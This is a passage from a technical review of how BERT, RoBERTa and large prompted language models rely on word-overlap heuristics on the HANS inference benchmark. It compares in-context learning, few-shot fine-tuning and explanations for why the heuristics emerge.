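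Megatron-Turing 530B, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 51.6% zero-shot on HANS, barely better than guessing. It put only about 70% of its probability on the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and was strongly biased toward one of them.

The developers then used in-context learning, placing solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Two examples raised the probability on the permitted answers to 100% and accuracy to 70.2%. Accuracy reached 73% with only entailment examples, used to offset the model's bias, and 78.6% with more examples and a shifted cut-off.

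With 32 examples and a correction for label bias, the model correctly classified 97.5% of the contradicting pairs with swapped subjects and objects, and 94.7% of the contradicting passives. BERT trained on MNLI scored 0% on both. The model's lowest score on any template was 26.2%, for pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary".

The examples came from HANS's own training set, so the model had some help with the format and style of the test. But the developers excluded examples from the same template as the pair being judged, and accuracy rose further when they included such examples. The model had a good deal more grammatical ability than its near-chance zero-shot score suggested. Sufficient size or training also seems necessary, because the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 stayed close to 50% regardless of the number of examples.

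### Larger and newer models

Small recent models can still score close to chance on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B IT, Google's one-billion-parameter chat model, with solved examples in the prompt. Amplifying the components that handle certain long-distance grammatical links by 50% raised the score to 54.9%. The overall score does not show whether the model was favouring one label.

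The prompts came from *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), which tested three Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models on all 30,000 pairs. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and the largest had 405 billion parameters.

All six models did rather poorly on HANS zero-shot. Adding one example to the prompt improved accuracy significantly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The larger models did better than the smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no HANS pairs in the training data of two models they built, so memorizing the test is unlikely to explain good scores in those models.

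A zero-shot score this sensitive to a single example measures how well the model handles the question format as well as grammar. However, the examples came from the benchmark's own data. Examples from MNLI, the kind of data that brings the heuristics back in fine-tuning, can have the opposite effect.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models zero-shot and with three random MNLI examples in the prompt. They used 3,000 pairs for each heuristic. The HANS columns below show accuracy averaged over the three heuristics, with pairs that support the heuristic before the slash and pairs that contradict it after.

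| Model | MNLI, zero-shot | HANS, zero-shot | HANS, three MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.4 / 84.5% | 94.0 / 87.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 82.6 / 64.5% | 95.0 / 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 65.2 / 60.8% | 93.8 / 23.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% | 68.8 / 43.1% | 99.8 / 2.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 98.2 / 16.3% | 92.4 / 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 53.5 / 82.0% | 76.6 / 63.5% |

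GPT-4 distinguishes supporting from contradicting pairs with about 90% accuracy overall. Mistral-7B is nearly as accurate on contradicting pairs but gets little more than half of the supporting pairs right, so part of its apparent robustness is a bias against answering "entailment". GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall zero-shot accuracy is 63%, almost the same as RoBERTa-large's, although it is a much larger and later model.

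With three MNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat-70B shift heavily towards "entailment". This resembles the effect of fine-tuning on MNLI, but the weights have not changed and three pairs are very few to learn a heuristic from. Another possible cause is the mix of labels among the examples. Megatron-Turing's answers depended strongly on that mix, and three random examples may not include all three labels.

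Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. This fits the LLaMA2 results when the prompt includes examples, since accuracy on contradicting pairs falls from 56% for the 7B model to 24% and 3% for the larger ones. It does not fit the LLaMA2 zero-shot results, where the 70B model scores highest of the three, or GPT-4's results in either setting.

Models can also rely on the heuristic when they reason step by step. Gemini-Pro was asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails that the professor recommended the bankers. It wrote that the two sentences were syntactically identical and then answered "entailment".

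Studies disagree on whether such reasoning helps on average. Yuan and colleagues found that adding worked explanations to the examples raised accuracy on contradicting pairs from 3% to 53% for LLaMA2-Chat-70B and from 24% to 51% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But Mueller and colleagues, who put eight MNLI examples in the prompt, found that eight of ten models were less accurate on contradicting pairs when a description of the sentence's grammar preceded the answer than when the answer was given alone.

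| Model | Bare answers: supporting / contradicting | With explanations: supporting / contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 / 82% | 99 / 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 / 81% | 97 / 59% |
| GPT-4 | 97 / 64% | 97 / 58% |
| PaLM 540B | 98 / 60% | 99 / 55% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94 / 68% | 98 / 51% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89 / 69% | 68 / 79% |

The two studies differed in their explanations and in how well the models did without them. Explanations could improve LLaMA2-Chat-70B much more, because it was answering "entailment" to nearly everything, while the base Llama 2 model already got 68% of contradicting pairs right. Mueller and colleagues also used only 300 pairs per label, so a difference as small as GPT-4's could be noise. GPT-3's drop is far too large to be noise, and is mostly a switch from preferring "non-entailment" to answering "entailment" almost every time.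 Judged by the 82% alone, GPT-3 would have seemed more robust than GPT-4.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that large prompted models are susceptible to the heuristics, but less so than the smaller models that earlier researchers fine-tuned on MNLI. Their results and those of Yuan and colleagues support this conclusion for the best models. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its scores may not apply to today's strongest systems.

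The choice of examples also affects the answers when the examples come from HANS. *DecodingTrust* (2023) describes prompts in which every example of a given construction had the same label. For some constructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed this false pattern, and GPT-4's predictions were completely biased in one case where the examples linked a construction to non-entailment. Other constructions had little effect, and GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead overall.

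*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) found that GPT-3 still had significant performance gaps between pairs that support the heuristics and pairs that contradict them on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS. The paper also tested GPT-3 on identifying duplicate questions, using examples from Quora Question Pairs in the prompt. Using fewer than 16 examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs but raised it on PAWS, the challenge set of scrambled questions.

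## A second test with sixteen examples per label

In a second experiment, RoBERTa-large relied almost completely on the overlap heuristics after fine-tuning on only 16 examples per label. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned it with the usual NLI prompt on 48 MNLI pairs, the smallest sample size that Utama and colleagues used. The models correctly classified 98.7% of the HANS pairs that support the heuristics and 7.4% of those that contradict them.

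The two studies appear to be independent, since Kavumba and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper and describe their own as the first to investigate the question. Both found that prompt-based fine-tuning leaves a model dependent on word overlap, but they disagree about how many examples this takes.

### Results on HANS

Kavumba and colleagues built on Gao and colleagues' published code and used the same hand-written template, training samples and best reported settings. They trained some models on MNLI and others on SNLI, all with K = 16, and tested both on HANS. Each score below is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

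| Training data | Part of HANS | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0% ± 0.4 | 9.3% ± 2.9 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6% ± 0.1 | 3.9% ± 0.3 |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4% ± 1.0 | 8.9% ± 2.2 |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8% ± 8.4 | 57.0% ± 17.8 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9% ± 7.1 | 20.6% ± 10.2 |
| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3% ± 3.9 | 17.6% ± 15.9 |

The models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" for about 96% of HANS, which gives a total accuracy of about 53%. Kavumba and colleagues report no HANS score for the untrained model, so their results show that the trained models depend on overlap but not that training caused this. The evidence that it did is the other study's zero-shot score of 62.6%.

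Training on SNLI had a weaker and much less stable effect. These models averaged 91.3% on supporting pairs and 31.7% on contradicting ones, or about 61.5% overall, close to the untrained model's score. They still got more than half of the contradicting lexical overlap pairs right. But the standard deviation on those pairs was 17.8 points, which means the best and worst of the three runs were at least 30 points apart, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. Utama and colleagues tested their SNLI models on the Scramble Test instead of HANS, so the results can't be compared directly.

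### Why the heuristic might appear so early

Utama and colleagues described a gradual decline in total HANS accuracy, which was 54.8% at K = 512. Kavumba and colleagues got a slightly lower total at K = 16. Their models also had only 66.7% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84.3% for Utama and colleagues' models at K = 512. RoBERTa-large can therefore rely almost entirely on the heuristic before it gets good at MNLI, as BERT-base did in the experiment by Rajaee and colleagues.

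The template is unlikely to explain the difference between the two RoBERTa-large results, because it is the same in both papers. Kavumba and colleagues print two of the label words in lower case ("yes" and "maybe"), which could matter because RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes". But they say they took the label words from Gao and colleagues, who capitalize all three, so the lower case is probably a typo.

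Training settings are harder to compare because Kavumba and colleagues do not list their batch size or number of steps, though both groups used the same learning rate. Gao and colleagues tried batch sizes of 2, 4 and 8, trained each model for 1,000 steps, checked it every 100 steps, and kept the version that did best on a small development set. If Kavumba and colleagues followed this procedure with a batch size of 8, their models could have gone through the same 48 pairs about 167 times.

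Utama and colleagues do not give the number of passes for their main runs. When they varied the length of training at K = 32, they used 10 to 50 passes, or 120 to 600 steps. Kavumba's models may therefore have trained for much longer on a smaller sample. Longer training is probably not the whole explanation, since the K = 32 models started to use the heuristics in the early passes and then changed little, but Utama and colleagues did not repeat this check at K = 16.

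The choice of examples could matter too. Utama and colleagues used five random samples for each K, but Kavumba and colleagues do not say whether their three seeds used different samples. Their MNLI accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, which would be surprising if the samples had differed, since Gao and colleagues got 2.3 points across five different samples. If all three runs used the same 48 pairs, the 7.4% comes from a single sample, and another sample might have given a noticeably different figure.

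The remaining possible explanation for the gap between the studies is the scoring rule. Kavumba and colleagues do not say how they turn three labels into two. If they took the most probable label instead of using the summing rule of Utama and colleagues, their supporting scores would be higher and their contradicting scores lower, which matches the direction of the gap. A model trained on only 48 pairs may be unsure often enough for the rule to matter.

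A reader can check the template and the learning rate from the papers, but not the number of steps, the samples or the scoring rule. Scoring one set of K = 16 models under both rules would be an easy way to test whether the rule matters. For now, the two studies together give better support to the claim that fine-tuning strengthens the heuristic than to any particular curve.

### Shuffled words and attention maps

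Kavumba and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models use word order at all. They randomly shuffled the words of each HANS sentence, leaving the final punctuation in place. "The president was advised by the doctor" became "The doctor by the president advised was", and the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president" became "The doctor the president advised". The models' accuracies against the original labels barely changed, and Kavumba and colleagues concluded that the models hardly rely on sentence meaning.

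A shuffled pair has no correct answer, however, so its "accuracy" only reflects how often the model predicts "entailment". Converting the scores on contradicting pairs into the share of "entailment" predictions makes the results easier to read.

| Training data | Word order | "Entailment" on supporting pairs | "Entailment" on contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Original | 98.7% | 92.6% |
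| MNLI | Shuffled | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| SNLI | Original | 91.3% | 68.3% |
| SNLI | Shuffled | 80.6% | 79.6% |

With shuffled words, both sets of models treat the two halves of HANS almost identically, as expected if they can only tell the halves apart by word order. With the original order, the gap between the halves is 6 points for the MNLI models and 23 for the SNLI models. The conclusion of Kavumba and colleagues therefore fits the MNLI models fairly well, though even they use word order a little, but it does not fit the SNLI models. The SNLI models' accuracy on contradicting lexical overlap pairs drops from 57.0% to 16.7% when the words are shuffled, so they must have been using word order to reject many of those pairs.

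Kavumba and colleagues also compared a model's attention weights on two similar inputs. At each layer, a model like RoBERTa updates the vector for every word by mixing in information from the other words, and the attention weights determine how much each word contributes. One input had the premise "The president was advised by the doctor" and the other "The president advised the doctor". Both had the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president", which follows only from the first premise. The model answered "entailment" both times, and the attention maps for its 24 layers, which display the weights as grids, looked nearly the same for the two inputs.

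The similarity between the maps is weak evidence that the model fails to register the change in meaning. Kavumba and colleagues compared the maps by eye for one pair of inputs. The two inputs share most of their words, so the maps might look alike in any model. To interpret the similarity, a reader would need maps of the same inputs from a model that answers both questions correctly, or from RoBERTa-large before fine-tuning.

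Similar attention weights can also pass on different information, because the weights determine only how much of each word's vector the model passes on, and the vector's content can change from one sentence to the other. Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour, so they use the maps alongside the shuffling test. The maps cannot show whether the fine-tuned model has lost the information about who advised whom or has stopped using it in its answers.

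### Cues in COPA

The paper also covers a different kind of task, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA). Each COPA question gives a premise, asks for its cause or effect, and offers two answers. For example, the model has to choose between "The liquid in the bottle froze" and "The liquid in the bottle poured out" as the effect of "I tipped the bottle".

A superficial cue is a feature that predicts the right answer without having anything to do with the task. Kavumba and colleagues distinguish two kinds. One kind appears in the answer choices alone, such as a word that is more common in correct answers. The other depends on the question and the answer together, as word overlap does in NLI.

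They split the COPA test set once for each kind of cue. For cues in the answers alone, they reused an earlier split based on which questions a RoBERTa model could solve after training on only the answers. For cues linking question and answer, they shuffled the words of the answers and trained RoBERTa models on the result. These models still averaged 78%. The questions that most of them solved became the "with cues" group, and the rest the "without cues" group.

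They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with a prompt on 8 to 100 examples in total. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training examples | Cues linking question and answer: with / without | Cues in the answers alone: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0 / 55.7% | 79.1 / 77.4% |
| 16 | 81.6 / 57.9% | 77.0 / 77.4% |
| 32 | 82.4 / 53.5% | 77.7 / 76.8% |
| 64 | 84.4 / 53.8% | 80.2 / 78.1% |
| 96 | 87.0 / 57.9% | 83.7 / 80.4% |
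| 100 | 87.9 / 54.2% | 84.6 / 80.0% |

With 32 examples or fewer, cues in the answers alone made almost no difference, but from 64 examples on they came with a gap of 2 to 5 points. Cues linking question and answer came with a gap of 24 to 34 points however many examples were used. The models did little better than guessing on questions without such cues.

The first finding is more convincing. A small model trained on few examples might not have had enough data to learn which words tend to mark a correct answer, and the slow growth of the gap is consistent with this. The finding is also encouraging for prompt-based fine-tuning in the range where people normally use it.

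The larger gap is harder to interpret, because shuffling the answers does not remove everything relevant to the task. Someone who knows what happens when a bottle tips over could pick the answer with "poured" even if its words were in random order, so part of the 78% may come from ordinary knowledge of this kind. The "without cues" group, which makes up about 18% of the test set judging by how the two groups' scores combine into the total, may also contain harder questions that a reader can only answer by paying close attention to the wording. The gap was already 27 points with 8 examples, which also fits a difference in difficulty. A score for the untrained model would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

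### A suspiciously high hypothesis-only score

Kavumba and colleagues made a similar split for NLI by training RoBERTa with a classifier head on MNLI and SNLI hypotheses without their premises. Such a model can beat guessing because crowdworkers' wording hints at the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, with the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". A classifier can learn to predict contradiction from "not" without using the premise.

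Kavumba and colleagues' hypothesis-only model scored 90.1% on MNLI, where the 2018 paper had reported 53.9% with a much simpler classifier. They concluded that MNLI contains far more superficial cues than researchers had realized, but results from other strong models do not support this conclusion.

| Hypothesis-only model | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, a simple word-counting classifier (2018) | 53.9% | 67.0% |
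| RoBERTa, in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa, in Kavumba and colleagues | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| T5-XXL, in *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) | 64.2% | 70.9% |

The SNLI scores of the three stronger models agree to within about a point, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports 72% for BERT. On MNLI, the other two score 62% and 64%. The 90.1% is close to what RoBERTa gets when it also sees the premise, which is 90.8% in *Adversarial NLI* and 89.8% in Gao and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the premises remained in the MNLI input, although nothing in the paper confirms this.

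An error of this kind would undermine the MNLI subsets built from that model. Kavumba and colleagues labelled pairs "with cues" if most of their hypothesis-only models got them right, and "without cues" otherwise. The few-shot models scored 69.5% on the first group and 38.6% on the second. But if the input included the premises, the second group is the roughly 9% of MNLI pairs that RoBERTa gets wrong even after training on the whole corpus. Many of these will be difficult or have doubtful labels, and a model trained on 48 examples would do badly on them whether or not it used cues.

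The results on the SNLI subsets are more reliable, and the gap there is smaller, at 82.2% against 67.1%. A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains cues, but a model that also sees the premise may not depend on them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether a RoBERTa model would override the answer that the hypothesis alone suggests, using 600 examples with edited premises. The model did take the premise into account.

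None of this affects the HANS results, which come from separate models that Kavumba and colleagues trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs. HANS also has its own division into supporting and contradicting examples. Those models scored 66.7% on MNLI and 78.0% on SNLI, close to the 68.3% and 77.2% that Gao and colleagues measured with the same prompt and number of examples.

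## Why more training examples strengthen the heuristics

Utama and colleagues attribute the growing reliance on word overlap to examples that fit the heuristic, since larger training samples contain more of them. Their control experiment supports part of this explanation. But random few-shot MNLI samples contain very few pairs with complete overlap, so models must learn much of the heuristic from other pairs.

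### Examples or training steps

Larger samples also meant more training steps, so Utama and colleagues ran a control that varied only the number of passes through a fixed sample. They trained RoBERTa-large on 32 examples per label for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes, and on 512 per label for 1 to 9 passes. In both cases, accuracy on contradicting pairs dropped in the earliest passes and then stayed roughly flat.

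One pass at K = 512 takes 192 steps, the same as 16 passes at K = 32. After 192 steps, the model trained on the smaller sample still had higher overall HANS accuracy. Utama and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters more than the number of steps.

The control is evidence against the idea that every step does a fixed amount of damage, but the same number of steps can change the weights by different amounts. After several passes over the same 96 pairs, a model may already label most of them correctly and confidently. The loss is then close to zero, and further steps barely change the weights. In a single pass over 1,536 pairs, every pair is new, so the loss stays higher and the weights keep changing. The control therefore does not show whether the larger sample does more harm because of which pairs it contains or because it changes the weights more.

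### How many overlap pairs a small sample contains

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies. The heuristics are nested, so each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the other two heuristics are right for about 95% of theirs. The 261 pairs that the lexical overlap heuristic gets wrong are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a dropped negation means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs that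 the negation rule doesn't cover, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

These counts give the expected contents of a few-shot sample. Suppose the three labels are equally common, so that each has about 130,901 of the 392,702 training pairs. All the supporting pairs are entailments, and a sample contains K entailments. The contradicting pairs are spread over the other two labels, from which the sample takes 2K pairs. The expected numbers are

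$$E_{\text{sup}} = K \cdot \frac{2158}{130{,}901} \approx 0.0165\,K, \qquad E_{\text{con}} = 2K \cdot \frac{261}{261{,}801} \approx 0.0020\,K.$$

| K | Expected supporting pairs | Expected contradicting pairs | Chance that the sample has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 74% |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 55% |
| 64 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 9% |
| 512 | 8.4 | 1.0 | about 0% |

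At K = 512, a sample of 1,536 pairs has on average eight or nine that support the lexical overlap heuristic and one that contradicts it. More than a third of these samples have no contradicting pair, and about 60% have none if negation cases are excluded. Utama and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible at the upper end of their range of K, where a model sees several supporting examples and usually no contradicting ones apart from negation cases.

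The number of training pairs with complete word overlap does not explain the heuristic at small sample sizes. The RoBERTa-large models that Kavumba and colleagues trained on 48 MNLI pairs predicted "entailment" for about 96% of HANS, although about three in four random samples of that size contain no pair with complete overlap. BERT-base predicted "entailment" for about 99% of HANS after training on samples of 192 pairs (K = 64), which contained one such pair on average. These models learned a strong rule either from almost no direct evidence or from pairs with partial overlap.

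### Learning the rule from partial overlap

Rajaee and colleagues measure word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on all of MNLI, sorted the SNLI pairs into seven bins by overlap, and measured accuracy in each bin. The table shows the share of pairs that the models labelled "entailment", calculated from these accuracies.

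| Overlap | BERT: entailed pairs | BERT: other pairs | RoBERTa: entailed pairs | RoBERTa: other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 86.7% | 99.7% | 82.4% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 92.9% | 17.0% | 95.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 13.8% | 91.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 8.1% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 4.9% | 78.5% | 6.2% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 3.3% | 68.6% | 4.0% |
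| None | 61.6% | 4.8% | 77.2% | 6.4% |

More word overlap generally makes the models more likely to answer "entailment", whether or not that answer is right. When overlap is low, they miss many true entailments, such as "People are outside" for a premise about a couple sitting in the grass. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. Some of it may only reflect the difficulty of these examples, since an entailment with no shared words requires the model to recognize paraphrases.

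The jump at complete overlap is much larger than any of the other changes. BERT wrongly answers "entailment" for 17% of the non-entailed pairs in the 0.8 to 1 bin and for 87% of those with complete overlap. This is probably because a non-entailed pair with nearly complete overlap usually has a hypothesis word that rules out entailment. If the premise has two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis has two women, that word is "women". When every hypothesis word is in the premise, only grammar can separate the labels.

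This suggests how a small sample could teach the heuristic without containing an example of it. A model could learn from ordinary pairs that a hypothesis word with no match in the premise counts against entailment. HANS hypotheses have no unmatched words, so the model answers "Yes". The more ordinary pairs a model sees, the more firmly it learns the rule.

The overlap rule is also mostly correct, which makes it hard to train away. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from cues that are necessary but not sufficient. It defines the probability of necessity as the chance that changing the cue would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the cue would produce the label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor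 paid the doctor". Replacing a shared word, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", usually breaks the entailment, so overlap is close to necessary, but HANS shows that it is not sufficient. A good model should therefore use overlap but not rely on it alone.

Joshi and colleagues also tested models trained on all of MNLI on HANS and on the MNLI development pairs with more than 80% overlap. BERT-base correctly rejected 82.5% of the non-entailed pairs among those MNLI pairs but 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. RoBERTa-large rejected 93.6% and 56.2%, respectively. They point out that the HANS pairs require knowledge of constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MNLI.

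Partial word overlap is itself informative about the label. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) trained a classifier on only the words that the premise and hypothesis share. It reached about 56% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. Part of that score may come from which words are shared rather than how many.

### Forgetting

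The source of the heuristic is a separate question from what happens to the grammatical information the model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could erase that information, leave it in place but let overlap outweigh it, or make the model more likely to answer "Yes".

Utama and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning erases knowledge gained in pretraining. Pretraining spreads grammatical knowledge across a model's weights, and the fine-tuning loss has no term that rewards keeping it. Each step adjusts the weights to fit eight MNLI pairs, almost none of which require the model to work out who did what to whom. Knowledge that the new task does not use can therefore degrade, and training on more examples should degrade it more. Forgetting would explain why scores fall on three different challenge sets. This explanation can be tested directly by penalising weights for moving away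 from their pretrained values.

McCoy and colleagues argue against the idea that NLI training erases what a model learned in pretraining, because the NLI dataset is much smaller than the pretraining data. This argument is stronger for 48 training pairs than for 392,702. But it is based only on dataset size, and a small dataset can still change a model's weights considerably if the model trains on it many times.

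### An easier cue

On the second account, the model can still extract the grammatical information but bases its answer on something easier to extract. Min, McCoy and colleagues called a version of this the "missed connection" hypothesis and contrasted it with "representational inadequacy", the hypothesis that the pretrained model never learned the necessary syntax.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested the general idea in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They started from two conflicting results. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as "the lawyer is the one who followed", from a model's internal vectors, and they recover such roles from BERT with over 90% accuracy. But challenge sets such as HANS make it seem that BERT has no access to these roles.

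"Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models" argues that a model's use of a feature depends on the evidence in the training data and on how extractable the feature is. The paper measures extractability by minimum description length. A researcher trains a classifier to detect the feature on progressively more data, and at each stage uses it to predict the next block of labels. The description length is the total number of bits needed to correct these predictions, so it is short for a feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately.

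In the first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. A target feature always determined the label, and a spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, accompanied it in the 200,000 initial training sequences. Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0% and 50% of the data with counterexamples, in which the 2 occurred without the target. When the target was "the sequence contains a 1", which is as easy to detect as a 2, the network learned to ignore the 2 with counterexamples in only 0.1% of the data. When the target was "the first number equals the last", which is much harder to detect (its description length is about 398 kilobits, against 0.37 for the spurious feature), the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the data were counterexamples.

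They repeated this with language models on grammaticality judgments, using 2,000 training sentences and 20 pairings of a target with a spurious feature. In one pairing, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the singular noun, so it is a counterexample. For each pairing, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly. The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5.

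BERT and T5 could learn all 20 target features when no spurious feature competed with them. A model can therefore have a feature available and still not use it. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models used it even if the training data did not favor it.

On this account, a model fine-tuned for NLI needs many counterexamples before it prefers grammatical roles to overlap, because overlap is much easier to extract. MNLI has only 261 such pairs. They make up 0.07% of the data, less than the lowest non-zero rate that Lovering and colleagues tried, but 11% of the overlap pairs, which is closer to the experiment's 5% condition. Lovering and colleagues did not test word overlap, and they say they have not established that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

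Two other studies support this. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words. Models with little pretraining could already represent linguistic features, but they still relied on surface features when both kinds fit the training data. Further pretraining mainly made models rely on the linguistic features instead. Fine-tuning might undo that reliance while leaving the features intact. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result from training on labelled examples to training by reward.

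### A shift towards "Yes"

The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning changes only how readily the model answers "Yes". Under the summing rule, the model answers "Yes" only when that answer gets more than half of the probability, and training makes the model more confident. If the probability of "Yes" rises on both supporting and contradicting pairs, accuracy on contradicting pairs collapses even though the model still ranks the two kinds of pair as before.

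A standard measure from signal detection theory gives a rough check. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the shares of supporting and contradicting pairs that a model labels "entailment". Assume that its scores for the two kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(a) - z(b),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Moving the cut-off changes $a$ and $b$ but not $d'$, which measures only how well the model separates the pairs.

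| Model | $a$ | $b$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, zero-shot | 57.5% | 46.9% | 0.27 |
| BERT-base, K = 16 | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.22 |
| BERT-base, K = 32 | 98.3% | 96.7% | 0.28 |
| BERT-base, K = 64 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.22 |

These figures come from Rajaee and colleagues' published averages, and $d'$ becomes unreliable as both shares approach 100%, so the small differences mean nothing. But accuracy on contradicting pairs falls from 53% to 1% while $d'$ hardly moves. BERT-base could barely tell the pairs apart before or after fine-tuning, so it had little ability to lose.

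RoBERTa-large is the more interesting case because it started with more ability to tell supporting from contradicting pairs. Its zero-shot gap of about 25 points between $a$ and $b$ implies a $d'$ of at least 0.64, and the models that Kavumba and colleagues trained on 48 MNLI pairs have a $d'$ of about 0.78. Fine-tuning may still have reduced $d'$, because 0.64 is only the minimum for the untrained model. If that model labelled 30% of supporting and 5% of contradicting pairs "entailment", its $d'$ would be 1.12, and fine-tuning would have reduced it by about a third. The separate zero-shot scores for the two halves of HANS would show whether $d'$ fell.

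Results on HANS alone cannot show whether a model has shifted towards "Yes" in general or is following an overlap cue that outweighs grammar. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the cue adds the same amount to every pair's score, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off. On pairs with little overlap, a general shift would produce more "entailment" answers and an overlap cue would not. The evidence favours the cue. At K = 512, BERT-base answered "entailment" for practically all of HANS but scored 61.4% on MNLI, which it could not have done by answering "Yes" to everything. In the overlap bins, the fully trained models also answer "Yes" too rarely when few words match.

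| Explanation | Probe on the fine-tuned model | New cut-off for HANS pairs | Counterexamples from one construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Recovers less grammar than before training | Little help | Do not help with other constructions |
| Easier cue | Recovers about as much as before | Restores much of the accuracy | Help with other constructions too |
| General shift to "Yes" | Recovers about as much as before | Restores the accuracy | Lower "entailment" answers everywhere |

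The most direct way to test whether the information survives few-shot fine-tuning would be to run the same probe on a model before and after. Utama and colleagues did not do this, and the probing results that Lovering and colleagues cite only show that BERT's pretrained vectors contained the information. Rewording the fine-tuned model's prompt would test whether the shift is specific to one template, but a change in the answers could come from either the wording or the model.

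### Adding counterexamples

Adding counterexamples to the training data directly tests whether their shortage causes the heuristic. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, generated from the same 30 templates as HANS but with none of its sentences. Of these pairs, 15,000 contradict a heuristic, compared with 261 in the original data. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for DA, which ignores word order and so cannot solve the templates that depend on it.

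BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same (84.4% against 84.1%), while DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. BERT also improved on comparisons from the Scramble Test, greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. So the training data can remove the heuristic, at least when a model is trained on every construction it will be tested on.

McCoy and colleagues withheld six templates at a time from training to test whether the models had only memorized them. BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects, a template it had not seen, but 0% on entailed passives, probably because the training set still contained many non-entailed passives.

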